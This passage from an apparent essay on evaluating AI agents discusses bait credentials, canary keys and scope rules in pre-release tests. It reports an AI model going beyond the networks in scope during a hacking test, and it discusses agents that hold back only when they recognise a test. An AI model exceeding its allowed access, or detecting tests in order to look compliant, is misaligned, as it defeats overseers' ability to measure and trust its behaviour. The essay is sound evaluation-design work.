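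Internet access used to be standard in AISI's hacking tests, but evaluators now have to justify it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of common standards for internet access in pre-release tests. Until such standards exist, each organisation has to decide for itself what counts as a sealed test environment.

### Objections to convincing bait

The argument for convincing bait is that an AI system may hold back only because it recognises a test. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also makes this argument. But making bait more convincing has drawbacks.

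Lukas Finnveden argues in *Being honest with AIs* that AI systems could reasonably distrust what people show them, because developers control so much of what these systems see and already test them in made-up scenarios. Finnveden thinks such tests are reasonable but have downsides. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* makes a similar point about the lies that people routinely tell in tests. The main concern in both is that an AI system wouldn't believe a genuine offer to cooperate. The same distrust could lead an agent to assume that a real company's token was planted for a test.

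This is a serious objection, but it applies more to training than to evaluation. Running a test doesn't change a model unless somebody later trains it on the transcript or on a description of the test, so evaluators can limit the damage by keeping both out of training data. Crude bait isn't a good alternative, because it could teach a model that every odd-looking key means a test. As a remedy, Finnveden proposes a policy that tells AI systems when a company intends to be honest with them. Evaluators could follow it and still plant tokens in tests it doesn't cover, but the policy would help only if models believed it.

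An AWS key that is valid but can't do anything may itself look staged. Nobody seems to have argued this in print about AI agents, and the evidence from human intruders is ambiguous. Bourke and Grzelak found that most people who tried their leaked keys attempted one or two actions and then left. They think these people wanted easy gains, but some may have suspected a trap. Others ran scripts that tried every possible action, and would have seen every one fail. Many AWS error messages also show when a policy has explicitly denied a request, so a few attempts could reveal that somebody had deliberately blocked everything.

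Tracebit warns companies against giving a canary small permissions to make it more believable, because this could put their real accounts at risk. Evaluators who run their own refund system don't face that risk, so they can let the admin token do everything a real one would, and the agent never gets a suspicious refusal. Suspicious refusals are harder to avoid with the cloud key, which is another reason not to use it as the bait.

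Others would rather tell the agent the rules than rely on deception. Anthropic now advises outside evaluators to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and stated rules greatly reduced misbehaviour in Siren. But rules don't always work. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's hacking tests listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol still went beyond those limits in one run. AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told the agents to avoid misusing the internet or manipulating people, and that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible without going out of scope.

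Anthropic's advice is meant to keep tests safe, and evaluators can follow it and still use bait. Every prompt for the payments company can say "Do not access the internet", because the evaluators have no reason to test the agent without that rule. A rule about other people's credentials would change what the test measures, so they can include it in only half of the runs and plant the same working admin token in all of them. Comparing how often the agent uses the token with and without the rule would show how much its restraint depends on the written rule.
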